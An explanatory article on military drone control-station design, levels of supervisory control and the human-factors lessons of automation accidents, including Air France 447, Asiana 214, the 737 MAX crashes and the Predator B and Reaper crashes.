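# Military drone operator interfaces and the record of automation accidents in aviation and defence

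## Control stations and the work of supervising automation

A military drone is an aircraft with no crew on board. Its operators work elsewhere, at a control station with consoles, screens and controls for flying the drone or telling it where to fly, and for working its sensors and weapons. Software does much of the flying. Airline pilots, warship crews and the soldiers who run air-defence batteries have a similar job. They set goals for a machine that mostly runs itself, watch it, and step in when it fails or meets a situation it cannot handle.

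For decades, accident investigators and psychologists have collected cases in which human supervision of automation failed. Governments and armed forces now argue over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated, and over decision-support software, which identifies, ranks or recommends while a person formally decides. Both arguments depend partly on how well a person at a screen can catch a machine's mistakes, and much of the evidence comes from older machines.

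### The Reaper's control station

The MQ-9 Reaper is a propeller-driven armed drone with a 66-foot wingspan. According to the 178th Wing's official fact sheet, *MQ-9 Reaper*, it has a remote crew of two, a pilot and a sensor operator. The pilot flies the aircraft and the sensor operator works the cameras, sitting side by side at two nearly identical consoles.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates transport accidents, examined a control station after a border-patrol Predator B, the maker's name for the same aircraft, crashed in Arizona in 2006. Its *Safety Recommendation* (2007) describes the consoles in detail. Each had a heads-up display for flight data, an overhead display for tracking the aircraft, and lower screens that mixed engine readings with warnings in no order of urgency, and the same tone sounded for every fault.

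Either console can fly the aircraft, so a crew can carry on if one locks up. In the station that the NTSB examined, however, a lever's function depended on whether its console was flying the aircraft or working the camera. When the pilot's console was flying the aircraft, pushing its "condition lever" forward opened the engine's fuel valve, the middle position closed the valve and stopped the engine, and the rear position turned the propeller blades edge-on to the wind. On the sensor operator's console, the same lever controlled the camera's iris and usually rested in the middle. A crew changing consoles therefore had to match the lever positions first, which the pilot in Arizona did not do.

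Distance also delays the pilot's control of the aircraft. A signal takes about a quarter of a second to travel up to a geostationary satellite and back down, so the pilot sees the effect of a command at least half a second after sending it, not counting computer processing time. SatNews (2009) put the delay in practice at 2 seconds. This hardly matters in cruise, but near the runway, a correction for a gust that comes two seconds late arrives after the gust has passed and can make the wobble worse. The Air Force therefore stationed a second crew near the runway to take off and land by hand over a direct radio link, handing the aircraft to a distant crew for the mission itself.

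A flight in December 2024 shows how often the people operating a Reaper can change. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2025), a local crew in the American military's European region launched the aircraft at 13:00 GMT and soon handed it to a crew in Missouri. By 14:50 a second Missouri pilot had taken over to give the first, who was scheduled for eight hours, a break. A new sensor operator took over at 16:00. At 17:00 the second pilot was briefing the first to take the aircraft back when a mechanical failure disconnected the propeller from the engine. Task & Purpose's *Details in an Air Force crash report open window on drone flights* (2025) adds that the Missouri squadron had flown Reapers since 2011, but no Reaper had visited its base until July 2024.

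Automatic take-off and landing, controlled by satellite, is replacing the local crews. AIN (2018), an aviation trade outlet, reported that the newer MQ-9B had taken off and landed automatically under the control of a crew about 300 miles away, using only a satellite link. European Security & Defence describes satellite-controlled landings as "becoming standard practice" for MQ-9 operators. Munguia, in the Air Force article *SLR*, says the aim is to end all manual take-offs and landings, on a date not yet set.

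### Other kinds of station

Not every station resembles a cockpit. The pilot of an RQ-4 Global Hawk, a high-altitude reconnaissance drone, has no stick, but clicks waypoints on a map and types in heights and speeds. The autopilot then flies the aircraft between the waypoints. Pilots of first-person-view drones, which are small and often carry a single explosive charge, steer by hand with two thumbsticks while wearing goggles that show the view from the nose camera. Other stations have screens for managing many drones at once, on which an operator assigns areas or tasks and software divides the work among the aircraft.

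All of these layouts are in use in 2026. Cockpit-style and waypoint stations remain in service for large drones, and the war in Ukraine made first-person-view drones a mass weapon. Screens for controlling many drones at once are newer and less common. The layouts also fail differently. An operator flying by hand can make a slip that affects the drone immediately, while a waypoint drone can follow a wrong number that somebody typed hours earlier.

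### What a remote pilot cannot sense

A pilot on board can hear the engine note change, feel the aircraft tilt or slow down, and see movement at the edge of vision, while a remote pilot has only gauges and a camera picture. *Human Factors in Accidents Involving Remotely Piloted Aircraft*, a NASA presentation, quotes a remote pilot who told Merlin, "It was like I had lost four of my five senses." The pilot also mentioned having a single forward camera and being unable to smell a fuel leak or electrical fire from the ground.

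Hobbs, in *Human Factors of Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, collected 90 incidents from 23 remote pilots by interviewing them in groups of two or three. The method relies on memory and cannot show how often such incidents happen, but it finds events too minor for an accident file. One pilot had commanded an aircraft to level off but could not feel whether it had, and the gauges lagged. The aircraft was 300 feet past its commanded height before the pilot noticed. Another pilot described landings during which the sensor operator swung the camera, which made the picture move as if the aircraft were turning.

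### Supervisory control and its levels

A slow link is a good reason not to steer a machine by hand. Engineers who worked on undersea manipulators and other remote machines reached that conclusion decades ago. In their approach, called supervisory control, a person plans, gives the machine a goal, watches it and steps in when needed, while the machine's own computer makes the rapid corrections. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) noted that automation was creating more and more jobs with very high responsibility "and very little to do".

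How much the machine does can vary a great deal. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed a scale of ten levels. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, a US Army primer on air defence, reproduce a later version by Sheridan, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The computer gives no help and the person does everything.
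2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out that suggestion if the person approves.
6. It carries out the suggestion unless the person vetoes it within a set time.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and its own program settles whether to inform the person.
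10. It does everything and ignores the person.

Landing a Reaper by hand is at or near level 1. Software that proposed a route around a thunderstorm and flew it once the pilot clicked "accept" would be at level 5. The lost-link profile, the path a drone follows by itself when its radio link fails, is at the top of the scale. The border-patrol drone that the NTSB examined flew a loop of preset points until somebody restored the link. It could not land without the link, so if nobody restored it, the drone would keep flying until it ran out of fuel.

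That last example fits the scale awkwardly because people had chosen every point of the route beforehand, and the levels describe who decides at a given moment, not who wrote the instructions. The levels also apply to tasks more than to machines, so one aircraft can be at level 1 on the runway and at level 10 an hour later. The step from level 5 to level 6 is particularly important for weapons, because an operator's hesitation prevents the system from acting at level 5 but allows it to act at level 6.

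Sheridan also distinguished sharing control, where a person and a computer handle different parts of a job at the same time, from trading control, where one hands the job to the other. Hawley and colleagues point out that an operator who switches a Patriot missile battery from semi-automatic to automatic is trading control. A handover is a transfer of control between automation and a person, between two crews or between two consoles. The crews on that December flight had completed several handovers in three hours.

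### Bainbridge's argument

The classic account of why supervising automation is hard is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from flight decks. Bainbridge argues that a designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates whatever can be automated and leaves them the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. In practice, operators are left to watch the machine and take over when it goes wrong.

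Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. An expert who has spent a long time only watching may overcorrect, and then be unable to tell whether the swings on the dials come from the fault or from his own actions. Operators have to take over when something is already wrong, so they need more skill than usual. Their knowledge also fades without use. They need an up-to-date picture of the process as well, which takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that plant operators might arrive a quarter to half an hour before a shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who has to act within seconds doesn't have time to do this.

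Watching is no easier. Bainbridge used vigilance studies, in which people look out for rare signals, to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively monitor a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can replace continuous watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm has failed, and people stop checking equipment that has worked for a long time. Engineers also install a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so the person cannot check its decisions as it makes them and can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

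The final irony is that the most successful automation, which rarely needs human intervention, may require the most spending on training. Bainbridge suggested that operators take hands-on control for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator where that was not possible. Automatic systems should also fail obviously, because one that quietly compensates for a growing fault hides it until it is beyond control.

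This argument draws on scattered studies, and the half-hour limit comes from tasks duller than many drone missions. Bainbridge also acknowledged that automation can help, citing work in which people controlled a single task better by hand but did better with an autopilot when they faced the full complexity of a cockpit simulator.

The Reaper's move to automatic landing fits the argument well. Munguia writes that crews will supervise every landing and can intervene immediately, but also that most MQ-9 aircrew have never launched or landed a Reaper. Their commands would travel over the same delayed link that ruled out landing by hand, so intervening presumably means breaking off the approach rather than taking manual control. Automatic landing may still be safer than the old method, depending on how rarely the system fails and whether the crew can see a failure in time.

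### Names for the failures

Situation awareness is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The out-of-the-loop problem is that people who monitor a system instead of operating it lose awareness and skill, which shows when they must take over. Suppose an autopilot has held a drone's height for three hours and then disconnects in icy cloud. The pilot takes a minute to work out that the speed has been dropping, and by then the wings are close to losing their lift.

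A mode is a state of an automatic system that determines how the system behaves and what each control does. The Reaper's engine computer has two modes. In automatic mode, it regulates the fuel and limits temperature and torque. In backup mode, the U.S. Air Force board explains, the throttle lever controls the fuel directly and those limits no longer apply. Mode confusion is an operator's mistaken belief about which mode the system is in. A pilot who missed the change to backup might push the throttle fully forward, expecting the computer to protect the engine, and overheat it.

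Complacency is checking automation too little when it has usually worked. For example, a crew whose fuel forecast has been right on fifty flights may stop comparing it with the gauge. Automation bias is following a machine's advice, or relying on the absence of an alert, despite available evidence to the contrary. An operator might record a truck as military because software labels it that way, even though the video plainly shows crates of vegetables on the back. The two overlap, since someone who has stopped checking will also miss contrary evidence. Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake of rejecting a machine's advice when it is as good as or better than the human alternative.

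### Sorting the causes of accidents

To compare accidents, investigators need a common way of sorting causes. Many military investigators use HFACS, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann developed from the psychologist James Reason's idea that accidents happen when weaknesses in several layers of defence line up. Its four tiers are the operator's act, the conditions behind that act, supervision, and the organisation. If a tired pilot skips a checklist, an investigator might code the skipped checklist as the act, fatigue as a condition, the supervisor's approval of the roster as supervision, and a shortage of crews as organisation.

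The scheme requires investigators to consider more than the actions of the last person who touched the controls. But it can classify only what someone recorded, and two analysts may reasonably code the same account differently. It can also identify no human factors at all, as happened when the board for the December 2024 flight worked through version 8.0 of the Defense Department's HFACS and concluded that they had played no part.

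There are several kinds of evidence on how people and automation fail together. Accident investigations reconstruct single events closely, often from recorded data, but rarely show how many times the same design worked without trouble. Mishap statistics and crew surveys cover whole fleets in less detail. Controlled experiments can isolate a cause, but usually in a simulator, where no lives are at risk. Inquiries into strikes provide the most direct evidence on decisions about whom to attack, though governments keep much of that material secret.

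## Investigations of airliner accidents

Airliner crashes are the best-documented failures of people supervising automation. One recorder stores instrument readings and control movements, another records cockpit voices, and investigators can compare the two almost second by second. The crashes of Air France 447, Asiana 214 and two Boeing 737 MAXs began with different faults. In all four, an automatic system did something the pilots did not expect, and they had from a minute or two to about ten minutes to understand it.

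### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots at the controls. Ice crystals then blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed from the pressure of the oncoming air, and the speed readings became inconsistent.

The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched from "normal law", in which software keeps the pilot from stalling the aircraft, to "alternate law", which lacks that protection. An aircraft stalls when the angle at which its wings meet the air, called the angle of attack, becomes too steep and the wings lose much of their lift. The pilot recovers by lowering the nose.

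| Time (UTC) | Aircraft and instruments | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | Autopilot and then automatic thrust disconnect. The left speed display drops from about 275 to 60 knots. The stall warning sounds briefly, twice. | The pilot flying takes the controls and pulls the nose up. |
| 2:10:16 | The aircraft climbs, with its nose up to 11 degrees above level. | The other pilot calls out the lost speeds and alternate law, and soon asks several times for a descent. |
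| 2:10:36 | The left speed display becomes correct again after 29 seconds. | The pilot flying has lowered the nose somewhat, but the climb continues. |
| 2:10:51 | The stall warning starts again and sounds for 54 seconds. The aircraft peaks at about 38,000 feet. | The pilot flying sets full thrust and keeps pulling the nose up. |
| About 2:11:42 | The captain's return coincides, within seconds, with the loss of all valid speed readings. The stall warning stops. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. | The co-pilots tell the captain that they have lost control. |
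| 2:14:28 | The recordings end. | Nobody has identified the stall. |

The stall warning stopped because the computers rejected angle-of-attack readings when the measured speed was below 60 knots, and the warning could not sound without a valid reading. It was therefore silent when the stall was at its worst. If the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice he responded by pulling the nose back up, and the warning stopped.

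Other signals were also misleading. The flight director, a pair of bars on the display that show a pilot where to steer, disappeared and returned in a different mode, indicating a climb of 1,400 feet a minute. The crew received a string of messages about lost functions, but none about the conflicting speed readings. Another alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning began. The pilot flying may have thought the aircraft was going too fast, because his training material associated the shaking of a stall with excessive speed as well.

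French investigators described a succession of events rather than a single cause: the probes became blocked, control movements upset the flight path, and the crew neither called for the unreliable airspeed procedure nor diagnosed the stall. The investigators also listed factors that could explain these events. Neither co-pilot had practised manual flying or the airspeed procedure at high altitude. The cockpit did not clearly show that the airspeed readings disagreed. The airline, the manufacturer and the regulators had also failed to notice that crews in earlier incidents were not using the procedure.

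The Air France 447 investigators compared 17 incidents in similar conditions. Crews had rarely used the airspeed procedure, and many had thought the stall warning inconsistent with what else they saw. The confusion on this flight was therefore fairly ordinary. The sustained pull on the stick was unusual, since the other aircraft had stayed close to their flight paths, and a bad display alone does not explain it.

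### Asiana 214

The 777 that crashed at San Francisco on 6 July 2013 had no failed sensor. The radio beam that normally guides aircraft down to the runway was out of service, but the weather was clear and the crew could see the runway. The pilot flying was an experienced captain but had only 33.5 hours of airline flying in the 777, according to *Mismanaged Descent* (Lacagnina, 2014), which draws on the full accident report. The instructor beside him was supervising a trainee for the first time, and a third pilot sat behind them as an observer.

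The aircraft was 450 feet too high about five nautical miles from the runway. To descend faster, the captain selected a mode called "flight level change". He had already set the target altitude to 3,000 feet, the height to climb to if the crew had to abandon the landing. The aircraft was below that height, so the automation raised the nose and added power.

The captain disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. According to the NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, this put the autothrottle into a mode called HOLD. The autothrottle normally adjusts engine power to keep a chosen speed, but in HOLD it left the levers where they were and did not control speed. A label on the flight display showed the change, but none of the three pilots noticed.

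Thirty-four seconds before impact, according to the timeline in the Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 777-28EER HL7742, Saturday 6 July 2013*, the Asiana aircraft was at 500 feet and flying at the planned speed of 137 knots. But its engines were still at idle and it was descending at 1,200 feet a minute, when about 700 would have kept it on the right path. The crew continued the landing, although Asiana's rules required them to abandon it at that point.

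At 219 feet the lights beside the runway all turned red, meaning the aircraft was far too low. The instructor said "It's low". The captain thought he meant height and pulled back, which slowed the aircraft further. About eight seconds before impact, with the speed down to 114 knots, the instructor pushed the thrust levers forward. The stall warning came at 103 knots and 39 feet. The landing gear and rear fuselage then hit the seawall in front of the runway, and three passengers died.

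The captain had believed that the autothrottle was "always working". Lacagnina reports that other Asiana pilots and instructors had similar misunderstandings. AIN's *Asiana 214* adds that Boeing's wide-body aircraft had used the same logic since the early 1980s and that it had confused other pilots too. This confusion seldom led to a crash in those three decades, but the crash record doesn't show how often pilots made the same mistake and noticed in time.

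Another rule in the automation nearly prevented the accident. With the autopilot off, having both pilots' flight directors off at the same time would have returned the autothrottle to its speed-holding mode. NTSB's *Operational Factors*, a set of slides from the investigation, describes an informal habit among Asiana pilots of turning both flight directors off and then one back on. This crew followed the habit loosely, and the two were never off at the same time.

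The NTSB's formal finding of probable cause was that the crew mismanaged the descent, unintentionally turned off automatic speed control, monitored the speed poorly and abandoned the landing too late. The contributing factors it listed were the complexity of the automation, its inadequate description in Boeing's documents and Asiana's training, poor communication between the pilots, the captain's training in visual approaches, weak supervision by the instructor, and fatigue. Asiana accepted that the crew had failed to monitor the speed, but argued, as GBH (2014) reported, that the autothrottle should have been designed to keep the speed up.

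### The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push its nose further up when the angle of attack was already high. Boeing compensated with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted, and it relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor. Neither the flight manual nor pilot training mentioned it.

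According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a pilot could stop or reverse MCAS's nose-down movement with switches on the control wheel. If the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

On 28 October 2018 mechanics fitted a replacement sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX in Bali. The sensor read about 21 degrees too high, and their installation test did not reveal the error. On the next flight, to Jakarta, the stall warning was continuous, the speed and altitude displays disagreed, and the nose kept dropping. The captain noticed that the stabiliser was moving by itself and used two cutout switches to disconnect its motor. When he switched the motor back on, the problem returned, so he switched it off again. The pilots adjusted the stabiliser by hand for the rest of the flight.

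A different crew took off from Jakarta the next morning with 189 people on board. The stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started at 6:20:35 local time, as the nose wheel left the runway. Nine seconds later the first officer reported that the speeds disagreed. At 6:22:33 the flaps finished retracting and MCAS pushed the nose down for about ten seconds. The captain trimmed it back up. At 6:24:31 the first officer said he could not find the checklist for unreliable airspeed.

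After the crew had extended the flaps again for almost two minutes and then retracted them, the automatic system pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered each push, though the last few only in part, and never used the cutout switches. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea.

Soon after an Ethiopian Airlines flight took off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, its left angle-of-attack sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees above the right one, and the stick shaker started. When the flaps were up, MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds. The captain partly corrected this, but about five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again. The pilots discussed the stabiliser cutout switches and apparently moved them to the off position, but the stabiliser was still set nose-down and they had to keep pulling on the column to hold the aircraft level. About 32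 seconds before impact, the recorder shows two brief nose-up commands from the electric trim switches, which suggests that the crew had turned the stabiliser motor back on. MCAS operated again five seconds later. All 157 people on board died.

#### The assumption about pilots

During certification, Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS moved the stabiliser when it should not. It classified the hazard as "major", a category below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", partly because it expected pilots to recognise the movement and correct it. Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, allowed manufacturers to assume that a pilot would take "immediate action" to relieve unusual forces on the controls.

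Boeing tested the hazard with pilots in a simulator, but it moved the stabiliser directly instead of simulating a faulty sensor. The test pilots therefore felt the nose drop without the stick shaker or the alerts about speed and altitude. On the real flights, one faulty sensor produced all of these together. The NTSB found that the pilots' responses on all three flights, including the one that landed safely, did not match Boeing's assumptions.

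This is stronger evidence about supervision than an account of one confused crew, because the manufacturer had written down how it expected pilots to respond and the flight recorders showed that they responded differently. The hazard classification also determined how strict the equipment requirements would be, so an optimistic estimate of the pilots' response had helped to justify a less demanding standard for the machine.

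#### Disagreement over the causes

Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors for the Lion Air crash and named no single probable cause. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) quotes their definition of a contributing factor, which is anything whose absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe. One factor was that MCAS relied on a single sensor. The list in the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives also includes the previous crew's failure to record the stick shaker and their use of the cutout procedure in the aircraft's log. Another factor was the accident crew's difficulty in managing the alerts and checklists, weaknesses that instructors had already seen in training.

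The Ethiopian report, by contrast, attributed the second crash to MCAS. The NTSB accepted that MCAS was a cause but wanted the report to include the crew's handling and the airline's preparation, according to AVweb's *NTSB Challenges Ethiopian Aviation Authority On Max Crash Final Report*. France's investigation bureau, BEA (2023), agreed with the analysis of MCAS but asked for more study of what the crew did before it activated. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reported that some people involved in the investigation thought pilot performance had mattered more than the design. Neither Ethiopia nor the United States was neutral, since Ethiopia owned the airline and the United States was home to Boeing.

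### Why both "pilot error" and "bad design" can be true

The agencies mostly agreed on what had happened in the cockpits but disagreed about which parts of it to call the cause. Asiana 214 would probably have landed safely if either the captain had watched his speed or the autothrottle had kept controlling it after he moved the levers. The crash required both failures, so it makes little sense to assign a percentage of the cause to each.

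"Pilot error" describes what a person did at the end of the sequence of events leading to an accident, while "bad design" describes something that made that action more likely or harder to correct. Bainbridge connects the two by arguing that designers leave people the tasks they could not automate, and that failures at those tasks then look like personal failings.

Repetition helps to distinguish pilot error from design problems. A pilot who misunderstands HOLD may be the problem, but if instructors at the same airline also misunderstand it, replacing the pilot will not remove the hazard. The same reasoning applies to the crews in the earlier Pitot incidents who did not use the airspeed procedure. But design does not explain everything. Two Lion Air crews faced the same sensor fault with the same software, and only the first found the cutout switches.

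### Accident rates and automation

Airliners became much safer while becoming more automated. Manufacturers usually sort jets into four generations in their statistics. The first, from the 1950s, had simple autopilots, and the second had better ones. The third, from the early 1980s, added electronic displays and computers that manage the whole route. The fourth, which began with the Airbus A320 in 1988, has electronic flight controls with software limits that help prevent stalls and other dangerous manoeuvres. Each generation has had a lower fatal accident rate than the one before. Early jets such as the Boeing 707 had several fatal accidents per million flights over their service lives, while the fourth generation has had roughly one per ten million.

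Christopher Hart, the NTSB's acting chairman during the Asiana investigation, gave the usual reading of this record when he said, "Automation has made aviation safer" (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *NTSB*, 2014). He also made the compatible claim that the Asiana crew had relied too much on systems they did not fully understand.

The fall in accidents doesn't prove that automation was the cause. Over the same decades, engines became more reliable, and simulators, weather forecasts, air traffic control and crew training improved. Aircraft gained automatic warnings of nearby terrain and other traffic, which leave the flying to the pilot. Manufacturers also fixed faults that investigators found. Older jets often spent their last years in service with poorer airlines or at less well-equipped airports, which makes it harder to compare generations of jets directly.

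Automation has very probably helped make flying safer. The Air France co-pilots were able to stall their A330 only after its software had stopped protecting it against stalls. But even a large benefit from automation would not show that people supervise it well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old autopilot fails once in 1,000 flights and that crews mishandle one failure in 1,000. That gives one crash per million flights. If a newer autopilot fails ten times less often, and crews who are out of practice mishandle failures three times as often, the crash rate falls to 0.3 per million even though crews have become worse at taking over.

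Even when airliners are safe on average, a new design may not be. The 737 MAX had two fatal crashes in fewer than a million flights before regulators grounded it, a rate closer to that of early jets than to that of other airliners of its time.

### What regulators changed

The clearest changes have been in pilot training. The FAA issued a safety alert in January 2013, six months before the Asiana crash, encouraging airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. A rule later that year required American airlines, by March 2019, to train pilots in slow flight, full stalls and manual flight without reliable airspeed, which is very close to what the Air France crew faced. French investigators had asked European regulators for regular practice of stalls at high altitude.

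Asiana's policy had been to use as much automation as possible, and its pilots usually left the autopilot on down to 1,000 feet. In its letter to the airline, the NTSB asked for more manual flying, both in training and on passenger flights. The FAA published broader guidance on managing the flight path in 2022. Such guidance is advisory, so in 2026 how much American airline pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights still depends largely on the airline.

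Rules on cockpit design have moved more slowly because they mainly affect new aircraft. Since 2013 the FAA has required equipment on new designs to behave predictably and unambiguously and to let the crew intervene. The rule did not require Boeing to redesign the 777's autothrottle. After the Asiana crash, the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014) called for simpler automation and for a low-speed warning suited to landing, which would account for height and the time engines need to build up power. The existing alert was meant for cruise and came too late.

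The FAA required changes to both the 737 MAX's software and its pilot training before lifting the American grounding in November 2020. MCAS now compares two sensors, operates only once for each high reading, and cannot push the nose down further than a pilot can counter with the control column. Pilots practise handling the failure in a simulator. The aircraft in service in 2025 and 2026 have the redesigned system.

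The assumptions about pilots affect more than one aircraft model. In 2019 the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA, which according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) included reassessing the MAX and other passenger aircraft and developing better ways to test designers' assumptions about pilots. An American law of December 2020 then ordered an expert review of assumptions about how pilots respond to failures. These measures are meant to get better evidence from manufacturers about real crews, but simulator tests provide only limited evidence because pilots who know they are being tested expect something to go wrong.

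### What a single accident can show

An accident report, however detailed, starts from a crash. To judge whether a mode display is dangerous, a researcher would also want to know how many crews used it safely, how many misread it and recovered, and how similar crews performed with a different display. Investigators rarely have these comparisons. The previous Lion Air flight came unusually close to providing one, because the same aircraft had almost the same fault, but it was a single flight with a different crew, and chance could explain why only the later flight crashed.

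Some conduct that looks damning after a crash is common. Asiana's crew should have abandoned their unstable approach at 500 feet, but the NTSB noted that about 97 percent of unstable approaches continue to a landing. Continuing was still a mistake, though it cannot by itself explain why this aircraft hit a seawall when so many others landed.

Hindsight also makes the important signal easier to see. A reader of the Asiana report knows to look for the word HOLD, while the pilots had to attend to the runway, their speed, descent rate and flap setting, and each other's remarks. "The crew ignored the stall warning" accurately describes the Air France recording, but it implies that the pilots recognised the sound and decided not to act on it, which the investigators could not establish.

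The recorders' data is also incomplete. On Air France 447, they did not store the speed shown to the pilot flying or the position of the flight director bars, so investigators had to reconstruct what he was probably looking at. They could measure how far he pulled the stick but had to infer his reasons.

The largest gap in accident files is the lack of cases in which automation saved lives. The files cover many of the deaths that occurred when automation and people failed together, but almost none of the deaths that automation prevented. When software stops a tired pilot from stalling an airliner, the flight usually lands and no board investigates. Airlines may keep data from such flights, but the event seldom appears in a public report, and even the pilot may not realise that a crash was possible.

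## Drone crashes traced to levers, screens and console settings

Several drones have crashed because a pilot moved the wrong lever, or because a lever did something the pilot did not expect. Similar accidents happened during the Second World War, when pilots of American bombers such as the B-17 sometimes landed safely and then raised the wheels, dropping the aircraft onto its belly. Alphonse Chapanis, a psychologist working for the Army Air Forces, noticed that the controls for the landing gear and the wing flaps sat side by side and looked alike, so pilots who meant to raise the flaps were raising the wheels instead. Pilots of the C-47 transport, whose two controls were quite different, did not have this problem.

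Chapanis proposed putting a small rubber wheel on the landing-gear control and a flap-like wedge on the flap control, so that pilots could tell them apart by touch. By his later account, pilots practically stopped confusing the two. Engineers call this shape coding, and American rules for airliners still require a wheel-shaped knob for the landing gear and a flap-shaped one for the flaps. In 1947 the psychologists Paul Fitts and Richard Jones analysed 460 errors pilots had made with aircraft controls and found that in about half, the pilot had confused one control with another.

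Half a century later, the Reaper's control station had two neighbouring levers that looked alike, and the function of one depended on which console was controlling the aircraft.

### Nogales, 2006

The Predator B that crashed near Nogales, Arizona, on 25 April 2006 was on a night patrol for US Customs and Border Protection (CBP). A pilot from General Atomics, the drone's manufacturer, sat at the left console, and a Border Patrol agent worked the camera from the right one.

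The pilot took over at 3:00 a.m., and soon afterwards one of his screens went blank and came back with frozen data. SKYbrary's *Q9, vicinity Nogales USA, 2006*, which reproduces parts of the NTSB's factual report, gives his account of what followed. He told the agent he needed the other console, and the agent left the station. The pilot then transferred control without running the checklist for matching the levers, because he was in a "hurry". The right-hand condition lever was still in the middle position used for the camera, so the transfer closed the fuel valve and stopped the engine.

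The pilot could see that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. The heads-up display on the right-hand console was not showing engine data, because camera operators don't use that data. A technician in the station heard the all-purpose warning tone and thought it meant a lost satellite link. The pilot also had trouble telling whether the second console had frozen. Recorded data later showed that it was working, and the NTSB concluded that he should have been able to restart the engine if he had diagnosed the failure quickly.

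Instead, he switched off the radio link on the ground, expecting the drone to climb to 15,000 feet and follow its lost-link profile. The drone began the profile, but without an engine it kept descending until hills or the horizon blocked any direct radio signal. To save its battery, it had shut down its satellite link and its transponder, the radio that reports an aircraft's identity and height to air traffic control. Controllers lost track of it as it dropped out of its reserved airspace. It hit the ground within 100 yards of a house but injured nobody.

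The NTSB cited the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of an instructor in the station as the probable cause. CBP had approved the pilot only with an instructor present, but his instructor was in another building when the pilot phoned for help. The pilot had 519 hours on the older Predator A, which has no condition lever, but only 27 on the Predator B.

A logbook recorded nine console lockups in the three months before the crash, including two on the day of the flight, before take-off. Staff treated lockups as routine and cleared them by switching the power off and on. Before this launch, they had also swapped the main processor boards between the two consoles, which the NTSB warned might only move the fault to the backup. The lever had also caused an earlier incident. In July 2004 a Coast Guard crew flying the Altair, a very similar drone, accidentally cut off the fuel while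 switching positions, but restarted the engine.

The NTSB made 22 recommendations, 17 to CBP and five to the FAA. It asked CBP to have the system modified so that crews could not accidentally shut down the engine, and to make warnings distinct and rank them by urgency. It also asked CBP to find the cause of the lockups, train pilots properly for emergencies, keep a backup pilot available and give the drone a way to restart its engine after losing its link. The FAA recommendations, listed in the NTSB's *Brief of Aviation Accident* (2007), included applying the emergency procedures for piloted aircraft to drones and requiring operators to report safety incidents within 30 days.

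### What the HFACS analysis added

Carrigan, Long and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology re-examined the accident using HFACS in *Human Factors Analysis of Predator B Crash*. They traced the pilot's mistake to the people who had let him fly. He had not completed five of his 32 required training events. General Atomics knew this when it asked a trainee government representative to approve him, and the representative agreed verbally, provided that an instructor was present. Predator B pilots had no simulator in which to practise emergencies.

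The analysis also identified a flaw in the backup systems. The drone's automatic system for relighting its engine needed the satellite link, which the drone shut down to save power when the engine stopped.

Carrigan and colleagues described the lever mistake as mode confusion and recommended a warning and a lock that would prevent a transfer when the levers did not match. They argued that more training would not be enough because designers should expect operators to make mistakes. They also wrote that the NTSB had concentrated on the immediate errors and missed organisational causes. That criticism is only partly fair, because in its letter to CBP the NTSB criticised the agency's maintenance, its supervision of the manufacturer and its lack of a systematic safety assessment. Both analyses relied on the same investigation, so their agreement about the lever does not independently confirm the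 finding. The reanalysis is most useful for explaining how an unqualified pilot came to be at the controls, which the NTSB's statement of probable cause addresses only by citing the instructor's absence.

### The wrong lever, twice

A Reaper crashed in the Seychelles on 4 April 2012 after its pilot pulled the wrong lever. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on the crash, the pilot took off and switched on the automatic speed control without first raising the flaps. A "Flaps Override" warning appeared, and the sensor operator read it out. The pilot needed to move the flap lever to clear the warning, but four seconds after the call he pulled back the condition lever instead and shut down the engine. A lock on transfers between consoles would not have prevented this, because he was already flying the aircraft from that console.

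The pilot turned back towards the airport. He moved the landing-gear handle down but did not squeeze the trigger that completes the command, so the wheels stayed up. The message "Ready To Lower Landing Gear" remained on his display until the crash, and neither the crew nor a second pilot helping them acted on it. The drone hit the runway on its belly, bounced, skidded, climbed briefly and came down in the Indian Ocean. Investigators recreated the flight in a simulator and concluded that the drone could have landed successfully with its wheels down.

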